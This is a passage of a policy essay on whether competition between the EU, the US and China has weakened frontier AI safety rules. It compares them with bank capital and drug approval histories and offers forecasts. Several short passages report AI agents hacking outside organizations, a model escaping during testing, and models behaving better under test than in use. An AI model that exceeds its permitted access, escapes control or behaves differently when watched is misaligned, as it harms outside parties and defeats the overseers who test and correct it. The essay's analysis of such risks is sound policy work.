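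These reasons are plausible, but they don't fully explain the change. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the original proposal tied the length of the delay to when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. The final law fixes the dates, so companies get the whole delay even if the standards arrive early. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the governments, called the law "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". Neither her statement nor the official reasons for the delay mentioned foreign rivals.

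For some systems the delay is permanent unless their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027, for example, can keep selling new copies of the same design without meeting the high-risk duties. The law also narrowed the Act's scope by moving machinery to a separate set of rules, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Companies that once had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough now only have to support them in learning about it.

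The same law also tightened the Act. It gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers over products that companies build on their own models. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, often called nudification apps, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe links the first ban to a scandal over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and it also covers general image generators if they predictably produce such images and their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. So a campaign for competitiveness did not stop legislators from adding a rule when the harm was obvious and the victims were easy to identify.

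### The duties on general-purpose models

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, as originally planned. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all makers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

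The AI Office acted quickly, sending model makers its first formal questions on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, after OpenAI's agents had caused security incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said of the Act, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He also raised the possibility of recalling models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its maker is still testing it.

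Enforcement could still be weak. The group Pour Demain, in a study cited by Lawfare, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that the office also depends partly on the companies' own criteria for what counts as safe. Hungary has proposed stricter supervision, with EU safety teams placed inside the companies.

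Late standards and competitiveness both explain why legislators relaxed the high-risk duties and kept the duties on general-purpose models, so it is hard to tell which mattered more to them. The high-risk duties depended on standards that were not ready, while makers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow. But the high-risk duties also fall on many European companies, and the model duties fall mainly on a few American ones, so a government that wanted to help its own industry would have made the same choice.

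### California and New York settle for less

California came close to enacting a much stricter law than Europe's in 2024, when its legislature approved SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations, along with some cheaper models adapted from others.

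The AI industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law covering only the largest models might create "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also warned against curtailing innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

A year later Newsom signed a replacement, SB 53, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. It applies only to developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million and leaves out the cheaper adapted models, so it covers fewer models than the earlier bill. It should have covered more if Newsom's main worry had been dangerous small models. The industry's opposition explains the difference better. That opposition may have included a threat to leave California, but companies would have had reason to fight the earlier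 bill even without foreign rivals.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report dangers. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments. CSIS reports that the first version protected whistleblowers and required outside audits, which met fierce opposition. The signed law does neither. It also adopted California's revenue threshold, which narrowed its scope. But other changes made it stricter. It now covers loss of control over AI and counts an incident as catastrophic at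 50 deaths instead of 100. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, much shorter than California's.

Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, used competition as an argument for the law in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. He described a company that spends six months on safety tests and loses customers to a rival that spends three. The next time, the first company also spends only three months. A legal minimum would relieve both companies of that pressure. Bores added that banks had stayed in New York after the state imposed cybersecurity rules on them in 2017. That is modest evidence, because banks may have had stronger reasons to stay than AI developers do.

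In 2026 Illinois approved a similar bill, SB 315, which does require outside audits. Illinois faced the same competition from China as California and New York, so this cannot explain why only Illinois kept the audits. The political balance in each state probably mattered more, and by 2026 there was also more evidence that frontier models could be dangerous.

These state laws may reach few companies. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, only three models had used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, all from xAI or OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which is enough to trigger the EU's strictest duties. These estimates are uncertain because companies seldom publish their figures.

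### Washington opposes state rules, then asks for audits

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and the White House said that the order's "onerous" requirements would "threaten American technological leadership". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Because competition was the main stated reason for the repeal, this is the clearest case in these years of the competition argument weakening a frontier AI rule.

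In 2025 the argument from competition failed to secure a federal ban on state AI regulation. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban in May, and its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. *The high price of regulating AI*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by the entrepreneur Sebastien Laye, blames the defeat on a late campaign against the ban and a split among conservatives, some of whom distrust federal power over the states more than they fear regulation.

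In this dispute, companies complained together that fifty sets of state rules were expensive to follow and that rules helped China. The first complaint does not depend on competition with China, and a single strict federal law would resolve it. But Google and the White House wanted a federal law that also had light requirements.

In December 2025 Trump continued the effort to curb state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the creation of a task force to sue states over those laws and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would override the state laws.

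The debate changed in April 2026, when Anthropic released a new model, Mythos, to only a limited group of users because it could find thousands of weaknesses in widely used software by itself. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the government was considering a process to ensure that such models were "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in June only invited companies to let the government test their models before release. But that month the government also blocked foreigners' access to Mythos and a related model, Fable. Competition between countries can lead a government to restrict AI models as well as deregulate them.

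In September 2026 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

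The federal government thus asked for the kind of audit that the industry had kept out of the California and New York laws a year earlier. The rivalry with China had not eased, so the change was probably a response to what the new models could do. However, a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

### China's binding rules

China has regulated generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023. Companies must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and keep output in line with "core socialist values". Much of this protects the Communist Party's control over information, so strict Chinese rules do not necessarily make models safer in the sense that California or the EU means.

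Chinese regulators also loosened their rules before adopting them. The final version dropped the first draft's requirements that every service be licensed before release and that companies meet an unrealistic standard of accuracy. Abiri connects these changes to China's wish to keep up with the United States, and cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. The connection is plausible, but Abiri concedes that researchers have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and changes in the text.

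China now plans to go further. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These are plans, and their strictness is still unknown. But China already has binding rules, so American officials who call for deregulation because China has none are starting from a false premise.

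The table marks a change as "tightened" if the final rule was stricter than what existed before, even if legislators had first proposed something stronger.

| Rule | What happened | Erosion or tightening | Part played by foreign competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Start postponed by 12 to 16 months; machinery moved to other rules | Later date, narrower scope | One motive among several |
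| EU duties on general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Unchanged | No visible effect |
| EU nudification ban | In force since December 2026 | Tightened | None visible |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Never became a rule | Possible; industry lobbying clearer |
| California SB 53 | Enacted in 2025 without audits | Tightened | Possible effect on what it left out |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in 2025 without audits or whistleblower protection | Tightened | Possible effect on what it left out |
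| Illinois SB 315 | Approved in 2026 with audits | Tightened | No visible effect |
| US executive order of 2023 | Rescinded in January 2025 | Lower level | Main stated reason |
| State AI laws | Senate rejected a ten-year ban; lawsuits and funding cuts threatened since | No erosion from the ban; threat of narrower scope | Main argument for the ban |
| White House Accord | Six companies agreed to audits | Tightened, but voluntary | Did not prevent it |
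| China's 2023 rules | Adopted without the draft's licensing requirement | Tightened | Probable effect on what they left out |
| China's planned legislation | Announced in November 2026 | Tightening planned | Unclear |

### Do rules slow AI development?

Abiri argues that deregulating to win a race makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow development enough to matter, and the safety a country gains by being first outweighs the danger from hasty releases.

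On the first condition, Abiri argues that leads disappear quickly. On a popular leaderboard where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, published models that others can copy, and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

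These figures are nearly two years old, and models with similar leaderboard scores can differ more on difficult tasks. In late 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones, which supports Abiri's claim that leads last for months, not decades. But a lead of a few months is worth more when models improve quickly, so even a short lead may be useful.

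Abiri's evidence on the second condition is weaker. IBM reports that common standards for tracking data let it clear outside data for use in 58 percent less time. A British program that lets financial companies test products under supervision shortened authorization times by 40 percent. But IBM was describing its own program, and regulators chose which financial companies took part, so those companies may already have been better prepared. Abiri also cites the fall in American drug review times after 1992, which came largely from hiring more reviewers. This suggests that a well-funded regulator need not be slow, but it doesn't show that regulation costs nothing.

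Abiri also concedes that bad rules can do harm. The American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most. Britain delayed its AI bill partly because ministers feared that prescriptive rules would deter investment, so concern about losing business can stop a rule before it is written.

Abiri's best reply to the claim that China is unregulated is ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu that regulators held back for about six months while they completed its security assessment. But Abiri also reports that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork became standard. The early delay shows that a review before release can set a company back in a fast-moving field, as American companies say. The faster reviews that followed suggest that much of the delay came from the system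 being new.

The American state laws are much less burdensome than the Chinese reviews. CSIS found that the laws that passed mostly resemble what leading companies already do, and they do not make a company wait for permission to release a model. Even Laye, who calls the spread of state rules "a self-inflicted competitiveness loss", would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. These requirements are close to those in SB 53, but Laye wants them in one federal law. The competition argument is therefore weak against laws like SB 53. It might be stronger against compulsory audits or licenses, but nobody has measured how much these would slow an American developer.

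Abiri's third condition raises a question the companies don't address, whether a country gains security by releasing dangerous models quickly. If rivals can copy a model's abilities within months, a country that skips safety tests gains a brief advantage and helps spread the danger. This argument is strongest for models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, because the harm crosses borders. It is weaker if a short lead lets a country prepare its defenses first. Giving Mythos to selected users before anyone else had a similar model is an example of using a lead this way.

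### How governments use AI rules against each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, treat AI rules as tools governments use to promote their national interests, while companies try to influence the rules in their own favor. They argue that governments must therefore choose between two risks. If countries' rules differ and companies can choose among them, companies may move to the most lenient country (regulatory arbitrage). If each country insists that everyone follow its own rules, regulation is fragmented and companies must satisfy many regulators at once.

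The EU has mostly accepted the risk of fragmentation. Its duties for AI models apply to companies that sell in Europe wherever they are based, so OpenAI cannot avoid them by staying in California. A company can still withhold a model from Europe, as OpenAI's chief executive threatened to do in 2023 before the Act passed. The White House has tried to reduce fragmentation within the United States by overriding state laws. Overriding them would help companies but also remove the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier models.

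Lancieri and colleagues expect some countries with similar interests to form clubs that harmonize their rules, but think that high stakes and conflicting interests will push many toward isolation. There are already signs of harmonization. CSIS found that the American state laws, the EU's code of practice and the companies' own commitments all require companies to publish a safety plan, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. It attributes the overlap to the same companies, academics and campaigners taking part in each debate, which also helps explain why the industry can accept the common measures.

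Agreements that include both China and the United States have been much weaker. The United States has rejected binding international limits on frontier models because it expects authoritarian rivals to ignore them, and China has opposed any framework that might contain its progress. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but Abiri interprets its only firm commitment as an agreement to meet again.

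## What the bank and drug cases predict for frontier AI rules

Frontier AI rules have a short and mixed record, so forecasts about them must rely mostly on older cases. The table compares four bank cases and four drug cases, listing the feared rival separately from the measurable competition.

| Case | Who feared whom | Measured competition | What weakened | Safety result | Strongest rival explanation |
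|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I, 1983–1988 | American banks feared Japanese banks | Japanese banks had over a third of international lending | American rule came three years late; Japan's banks could count share gains, and Japan later enforced softly | Capital ratios rose, but many Japanese banks complied only on paper | Anger about a bailout; Japanese domestic politics |
| London, 1999–2008 | Ministers feared losing business to other financial centers | None shown | Enforcement | RBS and HBOS needed public money | Belief that banks had become safer |
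| Above the Basel minimum, after 2008 | Banks feared less regulated foreign banks | Before 2008, foreign branches in Britain replaced a third of lost lending | Little on paper; Credit Suisse got delays and soft enforcement | More capital, but Credit Suisse collapsed | Recent bailouts explain the strictness |
| Retreat from Basel III, 2023–2026 | The United States, Britain and the EU feared one another | No clear loss of profit under strict rules | Level in the American proposals; dates in Britain and the EU | Not yet known | Lobbying and new appointees in Washington |
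| American drug lag and the 1992 law | Critics feared Britain was ahead | Average lag of 1.9 years, 1978–1987 | Inspections of device makers; later, the standard of evidence | Withdrawals about the same, more warnings | AIDS patients and drug companies |
| European drug agencies from 1995 | National agencies feared losing fees to one another | Companies could choose; nobody measured whether they chose leniency | Nothing proved | British withdrawals rose, cause unclear | Earlier staff shortages |
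| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Governments feared being late | Britain was 9 days ahead of the United States and 19 ahead of the EU | Evidence required in Russia and China | Benefits far outweighed harms | The pandemic itself |
| Drug trials and vouchers, 2025–2026 | American officials feared China | China passed the American share of phase 1 trials in 2021 | Enforcement under the vouchers; level, in draft guidance | Too early to tell | Drug-price deals and one commissioner's program |

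Somebody feared a rival in every case in the table, but in some cases the rules weakened little or not at all, so fear alone predicts little. Measured competition does not predict weakening any better. The clearest loss of business is in drug trials, where the response has been mostly faster procedures and draft proposals. The worst safety failure was in London, where nobody had shown that banks were about to leave.

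The Basel I result is the hardest to sum up. In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) reviewed more than 130 research papers for the Basel Committee and found that the average capital ratio of major banks in the leading industrial countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. They could not separate the accord's effect from that of investor pressure, and they warned that the largest banks were learning to get around the rule.

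Jackson and colleagues found no persuasive evidence on whether the accord had leveled the playing field. According to Quillin, investors saw the accord as a victory for Japanese banks, which Wagster says had captured more than a third of international lending.

Eight cases are too few to show much about six conditions, especially since all four bank cases concern versions of the same accord. A condition could fit most of the cases by luck, so the comparison is more useful for identifying weak conditions than for confirming strong ones.

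### Six conditions that might weaken a rule

Economic models suggest that rules on a country's own firms weaken more readily than rules on access to its market. Most of the bank cases fit this pattern. Complaints about Japanese rivals delayed an American capital rule, and European governments postponed theirs when the United States stalled. The vaccine case also fits, because the FDA kept its two-month standard after Russia skipped the main trial of its own vaccine. But Switzerland is tightening a rule on its own banks despite UBS's warnings, and the FDA came to accept single trials although no company could escape its rules. A market-access rule is therefore safer from foreign competition but just as exposed to domestic pressure.

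Rules might also weaken where harm is delayed or hard to trace. In London, the FSA supervised lightly for years before anyone saw the damage, while FDA officials in 2020 knew that a bad vaccine would hurt people in public view. During the American drug lag before 1992, however, the hidden victims were patients who died while the FDA deliberated, and the agency erred toward caution. Governments seem to neglect whichever harm is harder to see, which can make a rule too strict as well as too weak. The retreat from Basel III is a partial exception. Three large American banks failed very visibly in 2023, and regulators still proposed lower capital requirements, perhaps because few voters connect a bank failure with a percentage point of capital.

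The evidence is weakest for the idea that regulators relax rules when they have a duty to promote competitiveness or are funded by company fees. Britain's bank supervisor cited its new competitiveness objective when it delayed Basel III, and many European drug regulators said they felt pressure to promote their agencies as fast. But American bank regulators, who have no such objective, proposed bigger cuts. British drug reviews sped up before agencies competed for applications, and the EMA, which also collects fees, became slower than the FDA. A competitiveness duty probably makes a delay easier to justify, but it is a poor predictor of which rules weaken.

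Only the retreat from Basel III shows what happens when the largest market stops supporting a common standard. Britain and the EU delayed their rules, and the European Commission now plans permanent changes. The largest market has also helped spread standards. In 1987 the United States and Britain drew Japan into the first accord, and in 2020 the FDA's standard shaped the evidence that other regulators received. Over a longer period, European drug regulators moved toward the stricter American practice, after once accepting cheaper experiments and summaries instead of full data (Carpenter and Ezell 2024, *An FDA for AI?*).

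However, smaller countries do not always wait for the largest market. Long before the American retreat, New Zealand's central bank did not intend to adopt some core parts of Basel III (Lyngen 2012). Switzerland kept tightening its rules after that retreat began. GlobalCapital's *Financial regulation at risk of fragmenting as US deviates from Basel* reports that some banks want common standards to survive, so industry pressure does not all go one way.

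How strict the rules are depends a good deal on how recent the last disaster was. Amrein traces Swiss minimum capital ratios to the Great Depression and Britain's 1979 banking law to a crisis earlier that decade. Two large failures in 1973 and 1974 turned American supervisors back toward capital ratios. London's light touch came some thirty years after that British crisis, and the strictest modern rules followed the bailouts of 2008. But Japan enforced its rules most softly after its crash, and the American plan of July 2023 collapsed within two years of the failures that preceded it. Disasters seem to tighten written rules more reliably than they tighten enforcement.

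Governments tend to weaken a rule without changing its text when outsiders cannot easily check compliance. Japan did this with bad loans, Britain with supervision and Switzerland with concessions to Credit Suisse. Under the FDA's voucher program, the legal standard stayed the same, but senior officials reportedly told reviewers to overlook gaps. The 2026 US proposal, however, would openly cut capital requirements and drop a floor that foreigners could check. The difficulty of checking a rule is therefore a better guide to how it will weaken than to whether it will.

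### Which parts of drug approval carry over to AI

Several proposals would make frontier models pass an FDA-style review. Carpenter and Ezell define such regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and argue that the two powers reinforce each other. A company cannot sell without good data, so it tests more than it otherwise would. It will also need approval for its next product, so it has reason to keep the regulator's trust.

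Carpenter and Ezell then list the assumptions behind drug approval. A drug regulator can identify the product, because a molecule stays the same after approval. Developers and users can modify an AI model after its release by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and it is unclear when a modified model becomes a new one. A drug regulator also knows the firms. The leading AI developers are equally well known, but cheaper training methods could allow many smaller ones to enter.

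The risks of AI are harder to measure than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it will happen. No comparable method exists for the worst harms from AI, some of which nobody has yet imagined. A model may also behave better during a test than in use. Financial regulators have also underestimated risk, since American stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

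A drug regulator can also see whether a company is testing, because companies register their trials and outside doctors run them. AI developers keep much of their testing private. Even drug regulators struggle to get follow-up studies finished once they have approved a drug and can no longer withhold approval. Bank supervision depends on a large staff, and American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

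Carpenter and Ezell see the greatest obstacles to approving AI models as enforcing strict tests and the lack of reliable indicators of catastrophic risk, but they don't conclude that approval is impossible. The American government began in 1906 with the power to remove drugs after sale, and regulators took decades to develop the present system of trials. The comparison with drugs explains why legislators have started with safety plans and incident reports, which don't require anyone to say how dangerous a model is. It also suggests that an AI license might weaken in a way a drug license rarely does, because a regulator under pressure can pass almost anything without changing the rule if nobody can agree on what counts as failing a test.

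### Public release compared with training and internal use

A drug that fails its trials stays off the market and harms almost nobody. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unreleased AI model could still be stolen or copied. Developers also use their models before they sell them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025). One internal use is designing and training the next model, which a rule about public release does not directly limit.

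A rule that controls market access can also govern what companies do before they sell. The FDA controls trials partly because companies need its approval later, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most advanced models to manage risks during development if they go on to sell them in Europe. Models that are never sold are a harder case, and Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. It may, because the Act applies to systems supplied "for own use in the Union", and Commission guidelines give a model used for internal processes as an example of one placed on the market. But the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, as well as systems built only for scientific research.

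Pistillo concludes that the Act can be read to cover much internal use. Even on that reading, a company could probably stay outside it by keeping an unsold model and its output out of Europe. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. California can do this because so many of the companies are there, so this part of its law works much like a bank capital rule. It would be easier to escape by moving than a rule on sales would be.

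| Condition | Releasing a model to the public | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Rule binds home firms | Mostly no, since the EU and China regulate what companies offer there | Mostly yes |
| Harm is delayed or hard to trace | Mixed; sexual deepfakes are obvious, help with a weapon may not be | Often, because evidence stays inside the company |
| Regulator has a competitiveness duty or lives on fees | Partly; the EU's AI Office belongs to a Commission that campaigns for competitiveness | Same |
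| Largest market leaves the agreement | No binding agreement to leave; American federal commitments are voluntary | Same |
| Last disaster is long past | No mass-casualty disaster yet, but serious security incidents in 2026 | Same; some incidents involved models still under test |
| Compliance is hard to check | Less so, because outsiders can test the model | Yes, apart from the size of training runs |

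Under three of the six conditions, rules on training and internal use are more exposed to pressure from foreign competition than release rules are, and under the other three they are about equally exposed. The cases therefore suggest that governments will hold on to release rules more firmly, even though some of the greatest dangers may arise before release.

Control over market access also protects safety rules less for AI than for drugs, because an AI developer can stay out of the market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold place this at the last step of a game in which a government regulates, companies comply or evade, and the government then decides whether to enforce harder. Google and Meta left China rather than follow its censorship rules, and Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. A government whose citizens want the newest model may relax its rules to get it. Lancieri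 and colleagues therefore doubt that the EU's AI rules will become the world standard, as its phone charger rules did.

A common international standard would reduce the fear of being undercut, but the history of bank capital rules suggests it would go out of date. Oatley describes how disputes over who would gain delayed the revision of Basel I, and how German authorities held up the proposals to protect an advantage for their banks. The second accord came sixteen years after the first. AI models change much faster than bank lending did, so an agreement with fixed technical thresholds would probably need a quick way to revise them.

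### How AI differs from banks and drugs

Bank and drug regulators seldom faced the argument that a strict rule could lose their country a military advantage. Vice President J.D. Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri), and in the same speech he warned of authoritarian regimes using AI to strengthen their armed forces. Military rivalry should weaken rules on training and internal use more than anything in the bank cases weakened bank rules, because governments will want the strongest models for themselves and secrecy will make compliance harder to check. It can also tighten limits on public release, as when the American government blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

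An AI lead may also compound. If a better model helps its owner build the next one faster, a few months' delay could grow into a lasting disadvantage, whereas a bank can win back a lost customer and the American drug lag eventually closed. This is disputed, and Abiri's evidence suggests that AI leads have so far disappeared quickly, but governments might still act on the belief that a lead will compound.

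Grey and Segerie distinguish between catastrophes, from which people could recover, and existential disasters, after which nobody could learn from the mistake and write better rules. Bank regulation has depended on that kind of learning, since its strictest rules came after failures. If the first major AI disaster were existential, regulators could not correct their rules afterward. But a government that takes this danger seriously has a strong reason not to loosen its rules, because its own citizens would be among the victims.

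The two-country game from the economic models illustrates how these differences interact, again with invented payoffs. The last column shows how likely a rival must be to have lax rules before a government does better by loosening its own.

| | Both strict | Both lax | Undercutting a strict rival | Being undercut | Loosen if the chance of a lax rival exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercutting doesn't pay, but being undercut hurts | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 33 percent |
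| The lead compounds | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0 | 5 percent |
| The lead compounds, and each lax country adds a danger worth 1 to both | 3 | 0 | 1.9 | −1 | 52 percent |

In the middle row, falling behind is so damaging that a government should loosen its rules if it sees even a one-in-twenty chance that its rival is lax. The last row keeps the compounding lead but subtracts 1 from both countries' payoffs for each country that goes lax, to represent a disaster that crosses borders. A government should then stay strict unless it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be lax. Governments' beliefs about the danger may therefore matter as much as their beliefs about the race.

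*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. One was competitive dynamics, meaning companies or countries releasing unsafe systems in a race. On average, the experts put the chance that this would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 percent if nobody took extra precautions, and about 7 percent if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are opinions, and the definition of a catastrophe was broad enough to include a $100 billion loss, far less than the 2008 financial crisis caused. But the size of the drop suggests that the experts think moderate rules against racing could greatly reduce the risk.

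The small number of frontier AI firms and their need for computing power make lasting rules more likely. Carpenter and Ezell expect that the companies providing computing power could notice a large training run even if the developer did not report it. A bank supervisor could not detect a hidden bad loan from outside as easily. But monitoring computing power does not show what a company does with a model after training, and more efficient methods may let developers train dangerous models with too little computing power to reach any threshold. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed also gave these providers little responsibility for addressing most risks. Having few firms also creates a political problem, because a government may start to treat each one as a national champion, much as regulators have tended to side with their country's leading bank.

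### Predictions that could prove wrong

The confidence figures below are rough judgments that combine the bank and drug cases with these differences.

| Prediction | Deadline | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Under the White House Accord, at least one company hires its outside auditor late, or the minimum standards for internal controls come out late | January 31, 2027 | 65 percent |
| Neither the United States nor the EU requires permission before a developer trains a frontier model or uses it internally | End of 2027 | 85 percent |
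| The EU postpones or narrows its duties for high-risk systems again | August 2, 2028 | 50 percent |
| The EU's ban on nudification apps stays at least as strict as it is now | August 2, 2028 | 95 percent |
| The EU postpones, narrows or lowers at least one duty on general-purpose models | End of 2028 | 55 percent |
| The EU repeals those duties outright | End of 2028 | 5 percent |
| If Congress or the courts strike down the state frontier AI laws by the end of 2027 and nothing binding replaces them, the EU loosens a duty on general-purpose models | 18 months after the change | 60 percent |
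| If a frontier model plays a clear part in an incident that kills at least 50 people in a democracy, that country adopts a stricter binding rule | 18 months after the incident | 70 percent |

The predictions about the EU's model duties test whether delay, narrower scope and softer enforcement come before repeal. Legislators rarely abolish a safety rule when they can postpone it, and no government in the eight cases abolished capital requirements or drug approval. The prediction covers only laws that a parliament would have to undo, because a president can cancel an executive order alone, as a new American president did with the order on AI on the first day in office. If the EU repealed its model duties without first delaying or weakening them, the pattern would have failed its clearest test.

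It is harder to tell when enforcement has softened. If the EU has fined no frontier developer by the end of 2027, that could mean that companies complied or that investigations took time. Better signs would be a staff shortage at the AI Office or cases it closes without publishing its reasons. The accord's deadlines give a quicker test, since they fall within weeks and companies face no legal penalty for missing them.

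The same EU law tightened the nudification ban and postponed the high-risk duties, which fits the idea that rules on visible harms hold while others are delayed or weakened. A hiring system, which the high-risk duties cover, can reject good candidates and leave few identifiable victims. If the EU weakened the ban while leaving the high-risk duties alone, the idea would be wrong. The forecast chance of another postponement is 50 percent rather than higher because the current law sets fixed dates and companies have already had one extension.

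The forecast that the EU would follow an American retreat is less certain than the bank cases suggest. American AI companies must meet European duties in Europe whatever Congress does, so European companies would suffer less than European banks do when American capital rules fall. Without an American retreat, the chance of the EU loosening a model duty over a similar period is perhaps 40 percent, so the retreat adds about 20 points. One case could not confirm an effect that small. But if the EU tightened its model duties after an American retreat, that would be strong evidence against the comparison with Basel III.

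Rules on permission for training could turn out stricter than forecast. Governments have become more worried about frontier models during 2026, and a serious incident inside a laboratory might persuade them to license training before they license release. That would suggest that visible danger matters more than how easily firms can move.

The forecast about a deadly incident is based on thalidomide, the Latin American debt crisis and the 2008 crash, which all led to stricter rules. The confidence is only 70 percent because the American bank failures of 2023 did not lead to stricter rules, and because investigators may find it much harder to show that a model caused a death than that a bank ran out of money.
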